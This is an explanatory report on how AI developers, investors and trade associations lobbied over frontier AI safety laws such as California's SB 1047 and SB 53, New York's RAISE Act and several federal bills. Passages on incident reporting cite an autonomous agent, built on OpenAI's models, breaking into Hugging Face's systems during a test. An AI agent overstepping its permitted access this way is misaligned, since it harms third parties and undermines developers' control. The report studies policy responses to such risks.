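# How AI companies and investors respond to safety legislation

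## What do AI safety laws ask of developers, and who responds to them?

AI safety laws and bills aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that breaks into computer systems on its own. These are known as frontier models, and the few companies that train them are known as frontier developers. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, several American states and the US Congress have drafted rules for these companies. The developers have responded, as have their chip and computing suppliers, their investors and the associations that lobby for them.

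Most AI law concerns subjects other than safety. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists frontier model safety as one priority among several, alongside data centers, workers' welfare and civil rights. One California statute requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and another covers watermarking AI content. Neither is safety legislation in the sense used here.

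The easiest way to separate AI safety laws from other AI laws is by the size of the harm they address. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026), a bill from July 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly falls far short of that threshold, however many people it rejects. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill, stresses that the bill leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. The EU's AI Act covers both sides of the line, since most of it governs particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring, and one chapter governs general-purpose models.

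### Four kinds of duty

Transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, impose the lightest duties. They require a developer to publish a safety plan (often called a framework) describing which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and to report serious incidents to the government. The developer chooses its own safety standard, so a company with a weak plan can comply fully if it publishes the plan and follows it.

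What developers must report depends on how a law defines an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require incident reports within 15 days. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes events inside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach that prompted it.

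Independent evaluation is a greater burden on developers because they must show an outside body information they would rather keep private. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its plan, which Illinois will require every year from 2028, or a tester can examine the model directly to find out what it can do. Bills in Congress differ on who should do this work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would license private organizations to assess developers. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

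Liability is a developer's legal duty to pay for harm that its model causes or enables. Publication and audits have predictable costs, but the cost of liability is known only after the harm and grows with it. The case for liability is that the developer knows the model best and will take more care if it bears the losses. The case against it is that a developer may end up paying for a stranger's misuse, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe anyway. The drafting therefore matters a great deal, because a rule that punishes only carelessness is far milder than one that makes developers pay however careful they were. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into another firm's servers without being asked to, its developer would owe that firm for the damage.

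The heaviest duty is to stop when the government says so. Lawmakers have designed this power in two ways. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require a licence, so a developer could not release a model until an official approved it, and any official delay would mean lost sales. The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power, so a developer could proceed unless an official stepped in. The commerce secretary could suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Gottheimer's bill falls between the two. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could release it if the agency missed the deadline.

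The government already has some power to block AI models. The office of Rep. Lieu, the California Democrat who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, says the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. A law that explicitly allowed blocking would partly replace such improvised measures, and some companies might reasonably prefer that.

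This order of burden is rough. An emergency power that officials never use may burden developers less than a broad liability rule. Developers also do some of these things without a law requiring them. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, including internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A law requiring the same steps would change who can enforce them more than it would change the work developers do.

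### The main laws and bills

| Law or bill | Place | Date | Kind of duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | 2024 | Safety plans, audits, liability | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | European Union | 2024 | Safety measures, incident reports, power to restrict a model | In force |
| SB 53 | California | 2025 | Safety plans, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
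| RAISE Act | New York | 2025 | Safety plans, incident reports | Law; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier law | Illinois | 2026 | Yearly independent audits | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | US House | July 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, independent evaluation, power to suspend | In committee; Trahan revised it in November |
| SAFE AI Act | US House | December 2026 | All four | Discussion draft |
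| MONITOR Act | US Senate | December 2026 | Independent evaluation, approval before release | Just introduced |

Massachusetts legislators also took up a frontier AI bill in 2026. Lawyer Jonathan Tam's survey of state rules (Tam, in *United States*) covers California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Connecticut's law is narrower and deals with internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

Every AI safety duty now in force in the United States is of the lightest kind, and anything stricter is either a state audit rule that has yet to take effect or a proposal in Congress. These proposals have quickly become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the toughest of the three federal bills. It would even let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Its weakness is that most of its measures would begin only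 after 18 months.

### Preemption

Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. Congress decides how much to preempt, and companies care because that decision could determine whether SB 53 stays in force.

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), read the clause as broad enough to override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office confirmed the draft would "federalize" all three. California could not have enforced SB 53 under the draft, and developers would have owed similar duties to the federal government instead.

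Whether that weakens the rules depends on whether the federal standard is a ceiling or a floor. If Congress required published safety plans, California could add a yearly audit under a floor but not under a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, originally set a ceiling that would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would cancel only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Neither the SAFE AI Act nor the MONITOR Act would override stronger state laws.

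ARI, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, objected that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would cancel state laws at once, while the private auditors meant to replace them would need years to get going. ARI also read the preemption clause as permanent. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave its length as three years, the term in the June draft. As of December, AP found that lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones.

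### Who responds, and by what means

Frontier developers respond first, because the duties fall on them. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, also respond, as do the hyperscalers, which are companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta that run very large cloud data centers. Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in young AI companies that a law might later cover. Public shareholders own the listed companies, which have included Anthropic since November 2026. Trade associations lobby for many firms at once. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two of them, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft.

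Businesses disagree about AI safety laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models. Employees sometimes speak separately from their companies, or alongside them. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

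Companies respond to safety legislation most visibly through public letters, testimony and essays. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that included a government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, set his outline beside critics' demands for an outright ban. Private lobbying can differ from these public statements. Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Draft bills are good evidence of what a company wants because they have to settle details that an essay can leave vague, but outsiders seldom see them. US law does guarantee outsiders quarterly disclosures of how much a company spent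 on federal lobbying and which subjects it lobbied on.

Companies and investors also spend money on elections, often through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A company can threaten to leave a place that passes a law, either by moving its offices or by withholding a product there. Such a threat is easy to make but expensive to carry out, so it is weak evidence until the company acts on it.

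Shareholders can respond by buying or selling shares, without making a statement. A sale reflects a belief that the seller has staked money on, but sellers rarely give a reason, and a share price moves on many kinds of news in a day.

### Why their interests differ

A rule that slows the training of frontier models would reduce or delay Nvidia's sales of the chips used for that training. A hyperscaler, which buys those chips and rents out their use, would lose some rent, but it could also put off building data centers, which might please shareholders worried about construction costs. The net effect depends on whether the hyperscaler can fill the idle machines with other work, such as running finished models for customers. The effect on Alphabet is even harder to predict, because it trains frontier models, rents out computing and designs its own chips.

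A developer's position in the race affects how it responds to a safety law. The leader can slow down without losing its place if a limit binds every developer, but a limit that binds only some gives the others, including those abroad, time to advance. A company that publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has a particular reason to fear both liability and shutdown orders because it cannot recall copies that outsiders have made.

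Compliance costs can take a much larger share of revenue at small firms than at large ones. If plans, reports and an audit cost $10 million a year regardless of company size, they would take 0.02% of revenue at a firm that brings in $50 billion, 2% at one that brings in $500 million, and all of it at a start-up that brings in $10 million. This raises a worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself at the public's expense, because large developers might welcome requirements that their smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

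The capture argument is that safety rules protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. Legislators have mostly answered it by setting thresholds for coverage. The June draft covered only companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Thresholds like these greatly weaken the capture argument, because the rules burden the largest companies and spare start-ups.

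Companies below a law's threshold, and their investors, still have a stake in the law. A later legislature can lower the threshold, and a venture firm that hopes its start-up will become a large developer has to account for the rules that large developers face. Contracts can also pass duties on to other businesses. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to check their agreements with developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

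## Who fought California's SB 1047, and how?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In between, AI developers, venture firms and business groups sent them long letters about it. Wiener kept amending the bill as the letters came in, so readers can compare what each company asked for with what he changed.

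### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new AI model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth as much computing, so the bill would not have covered any existing model. The bill also covered fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if that cost more than $10 million.

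The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. The developer would also have to write a safety plan and publish a redacted version. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Cloud companies would have to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model.

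The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing risked up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that, plus damages. The bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, but several opponents described it as requiring much more.

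### Why start-up investors fought a bill about giant models

Andreessen Horowitz put up a website against the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains young start-ups, led an open letter that more than 140 start-ups signed, according to From the New World, a newsletter that itself opposed the bill. Very few start-ups spend $100 million on computing for one model, which raises the question of why they cared about the bill.

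Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered in an August 2 letter to Wiener that the threshold would not protect start-ups for long, but its evidence was weak. It noted that several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models, though the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. It also counted three existing models above a lower threshold of 3×10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained all three from scratch. It warned that growth in computing would soon bring many start-ups under the law, but overlooked the effect of falling prices on the $100 million threshold. As computing got cheaper, a training run of a given size would eventually cost less than that and no longer be covered.

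The firm was right about some of the drafting, though. The fine-tuning rule then had no dollar minimum, so cheaper computing could have brought small companies under it. The shutdown duty, as then worded, could apply to a developer's original model even after the developer had lost control of it. The bill also required executives to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury, and the National Venture Capital Association had already objected to the threat of prison, which NVCA (2024) listed first among the bill's penalties. Wiener fixed all three problems before the final vote.

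Start-ups had a better reason to worry about the bill's effect on models with published weights. Many start-ups build on these models because they cannot afford to train their own. If the bill made Meta stop publishing its models, they would suffer even though the bill placed no obligations on them. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that Wiener heard this worry from a skeptical crowd at Y Combinator's headquarters and told them that he supported open source. Meta also objected. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and demanded that developers meet standards that did not yet exist, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

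### Who should answer for misuse?

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business groups asked Newsom for a veto on September 6. They compared an AI developer to an engine maker that must guarantee nobody will ever build a dangerous car with its engine, and that is automatically liable if somebody does. By then the comparison was unfair, because the bill required reasonable care and covered only harms that a developer's model caused or "materially enabled". But the groups did raise a good question about whether releasing a model can ever count as reasonable care if the developer can never rule out that a stranger will misuse it.

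Anthropic (2024) had already argued the other side in a July 23 letter. It agreed that a laptop maker should not be held responsible for a terrorist who uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker can do nothing to prevent this. But it argued that an AI model is different because its developer can train it to refuse to help.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests works well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but less well once outsiders have the weights and can train the refusals away. The Assembly committee's staff noted that as few as 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behavior, while the bill left the original developer responsible even for versions that others had fine-tuned with almost a third of the original computing. They doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range. Meta and the Chamber had a valid objection,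 and the "reasonable care" standard only partly answered it, because a court would still have to decide what a developer should have done about modifications it could not see.

One of the Chamber's objections backfired. An early version of the bill exempted models that a developer could certify as harmless, and the Chamber pointed out that a developer would have to certify this before training the model. The committee agreed that this made no sense and deleted the exemption, so every covered model faced the full set of duties.

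### OpenAI's argument for leaving it to Congress

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21, after he had made his largest round of amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that only federal agencies have the expertise to manage them. He added that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. His reply was mostly fair, since Kwon objected mainly to the state, rather than the federal government, enforcing the rules.

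OpenAI offered a weak alternative to SB 1047. In its letter, it supported three bills in Congress. It said one would back the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would fund AI education. None would put a duty on OpenAI comparable to those in SB 1047. Anthropic wrote to Newsom on the same day and predicted that Congress would not act in time. More than two years later, Congress has passed no frontier safety law.

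Google also opposed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google with Meta and OpenAI among the companies worried that the bill might hamper innovation.

### What Anthropic asked for, and what it got

In its July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic refused to support the bill as written and proposed detailed changes. Its main proposal was to replace enforcement before any harm with deterrence. Each company would write its own safety plan, the state would punish lies about the plan, and a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. Anthropic promised its support if Wiener made all the changes, but said it "may or may not" support the bill if he made only some.

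Wiener announced his amendments on August 15. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Ten of Anthropic's requests compare with the final text as follows.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Final text | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the quality of the safety plan in judging "reasonable care" | Included | Yes |
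| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Yes |
| Remove the rule requiring uniform prices for computing and models | Removed | Yes |
| Exempt fine-tuning below $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Exempts fine-tuning below $10 million | Mostly |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main duties | Partly |
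| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for unsafe practices need harm or an imminent threat, but courts can issue orders earlier | Partly |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | No |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the plan | Broader protection kept | No |
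| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept | No |

The clearest case of a request making it into the bill is Anthropic's on safety plans. In June the bill required a plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. In July Anthropic asked for a clause making the quality of the plan a factor in whether a developer had exercised "reasonable care". In August Wiener changed "assurance" to "care" throughout, and the final text listed the quality of the plan first among four factors for a court to weigh. Another factor was how the plan compared with those of similar developers. This favored companies that already had good plans. Anthropic, which noted in its letter that its own plan had been the first in the industry, stood to benefit, though its advice may well have been sincere.

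Anthropic's influence on the fine-tuning change is less clear. The $10 million figure matches Anthropic's letter, but Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the same clause, and Calvin presented the change as protection for open-source developers. Wiener also adopted only the stricter half of Anthropic's formula. The full formula would have exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million fine-tuning a model that cost $1 billion to train.

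Anthropic got a concession when Wiener removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill. But he also gave the Government Operations Agency power to issue binding rules for auditors, where the Division could only have offered guidance. Anthropic soon complained about the agency's new power.

Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog thought they had weakened the bill, as it wrote in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. The amendments did little to win over opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill, and OpenAI sent its letter of opposition six days after the amendments.

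Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on Anthropic's behalf on August 21 (Anthropic, 2024). He called the new version "halfway" between the original and what Anthropic had proposed, which fits the table well. He thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that Anthropic was not certain. He praised the honesty requirement and the link between liability and good planning. His main remaining concerns were the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm and the unclear role of the auditors. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. This did not break Anthropic's word, because in July it had promised support only if it got everything it asked for.

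### Support from employees, researchers and Elon Musk

Employees of the labs got whistleblower protections into the bill that Anthropic wanted out. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter on the right to warn the public about AI risks. They complained that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet illegal. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that the Assembly privacy committee quoted the letter at the top of its analysis and recommended stronger protections, and that Wiener expanded them. The final text protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic called the protections too broad in both of its letters.

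Two former OpenAI researchers later criticized the company's opposition in their own letter, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Axios counted Elon Musk among the bill's cautious supporters. Unlike most of the other prominent supporters, he owned a company, the frontier developer xAI, that stood to bear the bill's costs.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also backed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that it wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised voluntarily. This was mostly true of the safety plans, but not of the yearly audit, the penalties or the cloud companies' identity checks. According to Anthropic's July letter, 16 companies had committed in May to publish safety frameworks.

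### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May, according to the vote history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the bill got milder. The Assembly's 48 votes were short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

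Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress publicly opposed the bill, and several urged Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto it. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker, thanking Wiener and the Assembly for the improvements but saying the bill still had substantial problems.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to using a model's size and cost to decide whether to regulate it. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting.

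The first objection has some force, because the state could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold without new legislation, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. Newsom did not mention, though, that the state could update the computing threshold every year from 2027. His second objection is weaker, because the same general-purpose model can draft emails and help with a bioweapon, and the bill's safety tests concerned only critical harms. The blogger thezvi added in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

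### Did lobbying cause the veto?

Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents had asked, and some of his reasons matched theirs. Three weeks earlier, the Chamber had told him that the bill equated a model's size with its risk and would miss cheaper models, and that the state should regulate uses of AI rather than its development. The growing opposition in the Senate also suggests that the campaign was changing minds in Sacramento.

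There are good reasons to doubt that the opponents persuaded Newsom, however. The Assembly committee's staff had discussed the problem with regulating models by size in June, so he did not need the Chamber to point it out. He had also warned against over-regulating AI at a Berkeley symposium earlier in the year, and the Chamber quoted that warning to him. He rejected some of the opponents' main claims, too. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he thought that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, which contradicted OpenAI's argument. Taken literally, his complaint about small models would justify a law that covered more companies, which Andreessen Horowitz did not want.

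Lobbying probably made the veto more likely, but the letters are not enough to establish that Newsom would have signed the bill without it. He may have already agreed with the opponents, or he may have been listening to Pelosi more than to any company. Public letters also leave out private meetings and phone calls, so finding out would require records of who contacted his office that September and what they asked for.

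Newsom's next step did please the opponents. He asked a group of experts to help design new rules. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had campaigned against SB 1047. Fortune (2024) noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The group favored checking what developers disclose, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around that idea. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" SB 1047, but a year earlier it had told Newsom that SB 1047 would let each company decide the details of its safety plan.

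## Which later state laws did the companies back or resist?

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt at a frontier safety law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York followed in December and Illinois in July 2026. The Massachusetts Senate has passed the strictest version yet, but the House has not agreed to it. These laws and bills share much of their wording and differ mainly in what they add, so when a company supports one and opposes another, it is fairly clear which duty it objects to.

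### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and threshold of 10^26 computing operations. It replaced the test based on a model's computing cost with one based on the developer's size, so the full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

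SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no identity checks on cloud customers and no audits. Developers must disclose whether and how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The maximum fine is $1 million, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called the law "a step forward" but wanted stronger outside evaluations. Fortune (2025) counted him among the experts who found the penalties weak.

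SB 53 adopted several changes that Anthropic had failed to get into SB 1047, including a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and the removal of the cloud checks. But it left out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had proposed alongside them, so it required less on that point than Anthropic had offered.

### How SB 53 got weaker on its way to Newsom

Wiener made SB 53 less strict between August and September 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he made the cuts "to address opposition concerns". He removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would also send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of publishing those assessments.

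The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sent a letter on August 21 opposing the bill. It argued that audits were premature because the industry had no agreed auditing standards and few established auditors, and that audits could expose trade secrets. Both were fair points in 2025, although the bill gave auditors more than four years to prepare.

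The letter also complained that the bill would make companies report trivial incidents, such as an employee gaining access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changing nothing. The amended bill counted unauthorized access to weights as an incident only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. This solved the association's problem but went much too far, because if a spy stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was killed or injured.

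Wiener also narrowed the rule on losing control of a model. The August version covered loss of control that caused death, injury or property damage, and the September version dropped property damage. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems the following summer without injuring anyone, so the final law probably did not require a report to California, though the August version might have.

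The association lost on other points. SB 53 still regulates the largest models instead of particular risky uses, still requires developers to publish their safety plans, and keeps the 15-day deadline that the association called unreasonable in its letter. Other groups were lobbying at the same time, so the letter may not have caused any particular change.

### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter of SB 53. It endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the last round of amendments, saying it would turn practices that Anthropic and several rivals already followed into law. Complying would therefore cost Anthropic little. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety. This is a good argument, because a company that spends money on testing is at a disadvantage if its rivals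 can quietly stop. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, but it did not ask Wiener to restore the audits.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), urged Newsom on August 11 to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code, and it had committed to testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. Under this proposal, OpenAI would probably not have had to do anything more to comply with California's rules.

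Lehane had a point that federal testers can use classified information that a state cannot get. But a CAISI agreement is a poor substitute for SB 53, because it covers testing for abilities that threaten national security and does not require a company to publish a safety plan or report incidents to California.

Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 53. Government Technology called them two of its most vocal opponents, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a Politico report that neither had opposed it publicly. For OpenAI, the answer depends partly on what counts as opposition. In his letter, Lehane asked for an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's effect on OpenAI, but he didn't name SB 53 or ask for a veto.

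OpenAI and Meta were both friendlier to SB 53 after Newsom signed it. OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. It may have meant a clause that lets the state's emergency office designate federal rules that meet certain conditions. Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. This was a change of tone for Meta, which had attacked SB 1047 a year earlier, but the company risked little by praising a law that had already been signed.

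Andreessen Horowitz remained critical of SB 53. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, praised some provisions for start-ups but said that regulating how companies develop AI "risks squeezing out startups". This argument was weaker than it had been against SB 1047, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a model above the computing threshold. Even then, it only has to publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, report serious incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. McCune also objected that SB 53 might lead to 50 different sets of state rules.

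Trade associations were more hostile to the bill than the companies were. The Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association urged Newsom to veto it, and Lima-Strong notes that some of the AI companies are members of these groups. A company can therefore welcome a law, or keep quiet about it, while its association opposes it. The Assembly committee's summary lists Google as neither a supporter nor an opponent.

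The bill passed the Senate 29–8 and the Assembly 45–7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). The Senate had passed an earlier, stricter version 37–0. Opposition to SB 1047 also grew while that bill was being softened.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The June text, like SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewrite removed that ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

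New York initially passed an audit requirement, which was also dropped during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The talks were private, so readers cannot match each company's requests to changes in the text as they can for SB 1047. But the final version is good evidence of what the industry could accept, because it closely follows California's law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the two laws as a single template.

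Hochul may have had her own reasons for copying California, since matching rules are easier for a state to defend and for companies to follow. But New York chose the weaker rules on audits and fines, though it could have kept the stricter version of either and still matched California on definitions and reporting. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, later became a target of industry-funded election spending.

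### Illinois: a liability shield, then an audit

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444, an Illinois liability bill that State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February. The bill would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (PPC Land, 2026). Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including cases where a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

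Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a safety test, and its model then helped someone release a toxin that killed 150 people. Under SB 1047, a court could have considered whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Under SB 3444, the victims' families could not have won a case based on carelessness. If the toxin had killed 20 people, SB 3444's liability shield would not have applied, and the families could have sued for negligence. The bill would have protected developers only when the harm was enormous, which is when victims would most need compensation.

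The Illinois shield would have rewarded large developers for publishing safety information that California already required them to publish and New York was about to require. Without those laws, there would be a stronger case for the shield, since legal protection might encourage companies to publish more about their safety work.

OpenAI backed the Illinois bill as a path to consistent state rules, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Challenges OpenAI-Backed Illinois Bill to Limit AI Liability*. That was an odd reason, because the bill included a liability shield that neither California nor New York offered. The bill also let developers comply by adopting EU safety requirements, much as Lehane had asked California to allow in 2025.

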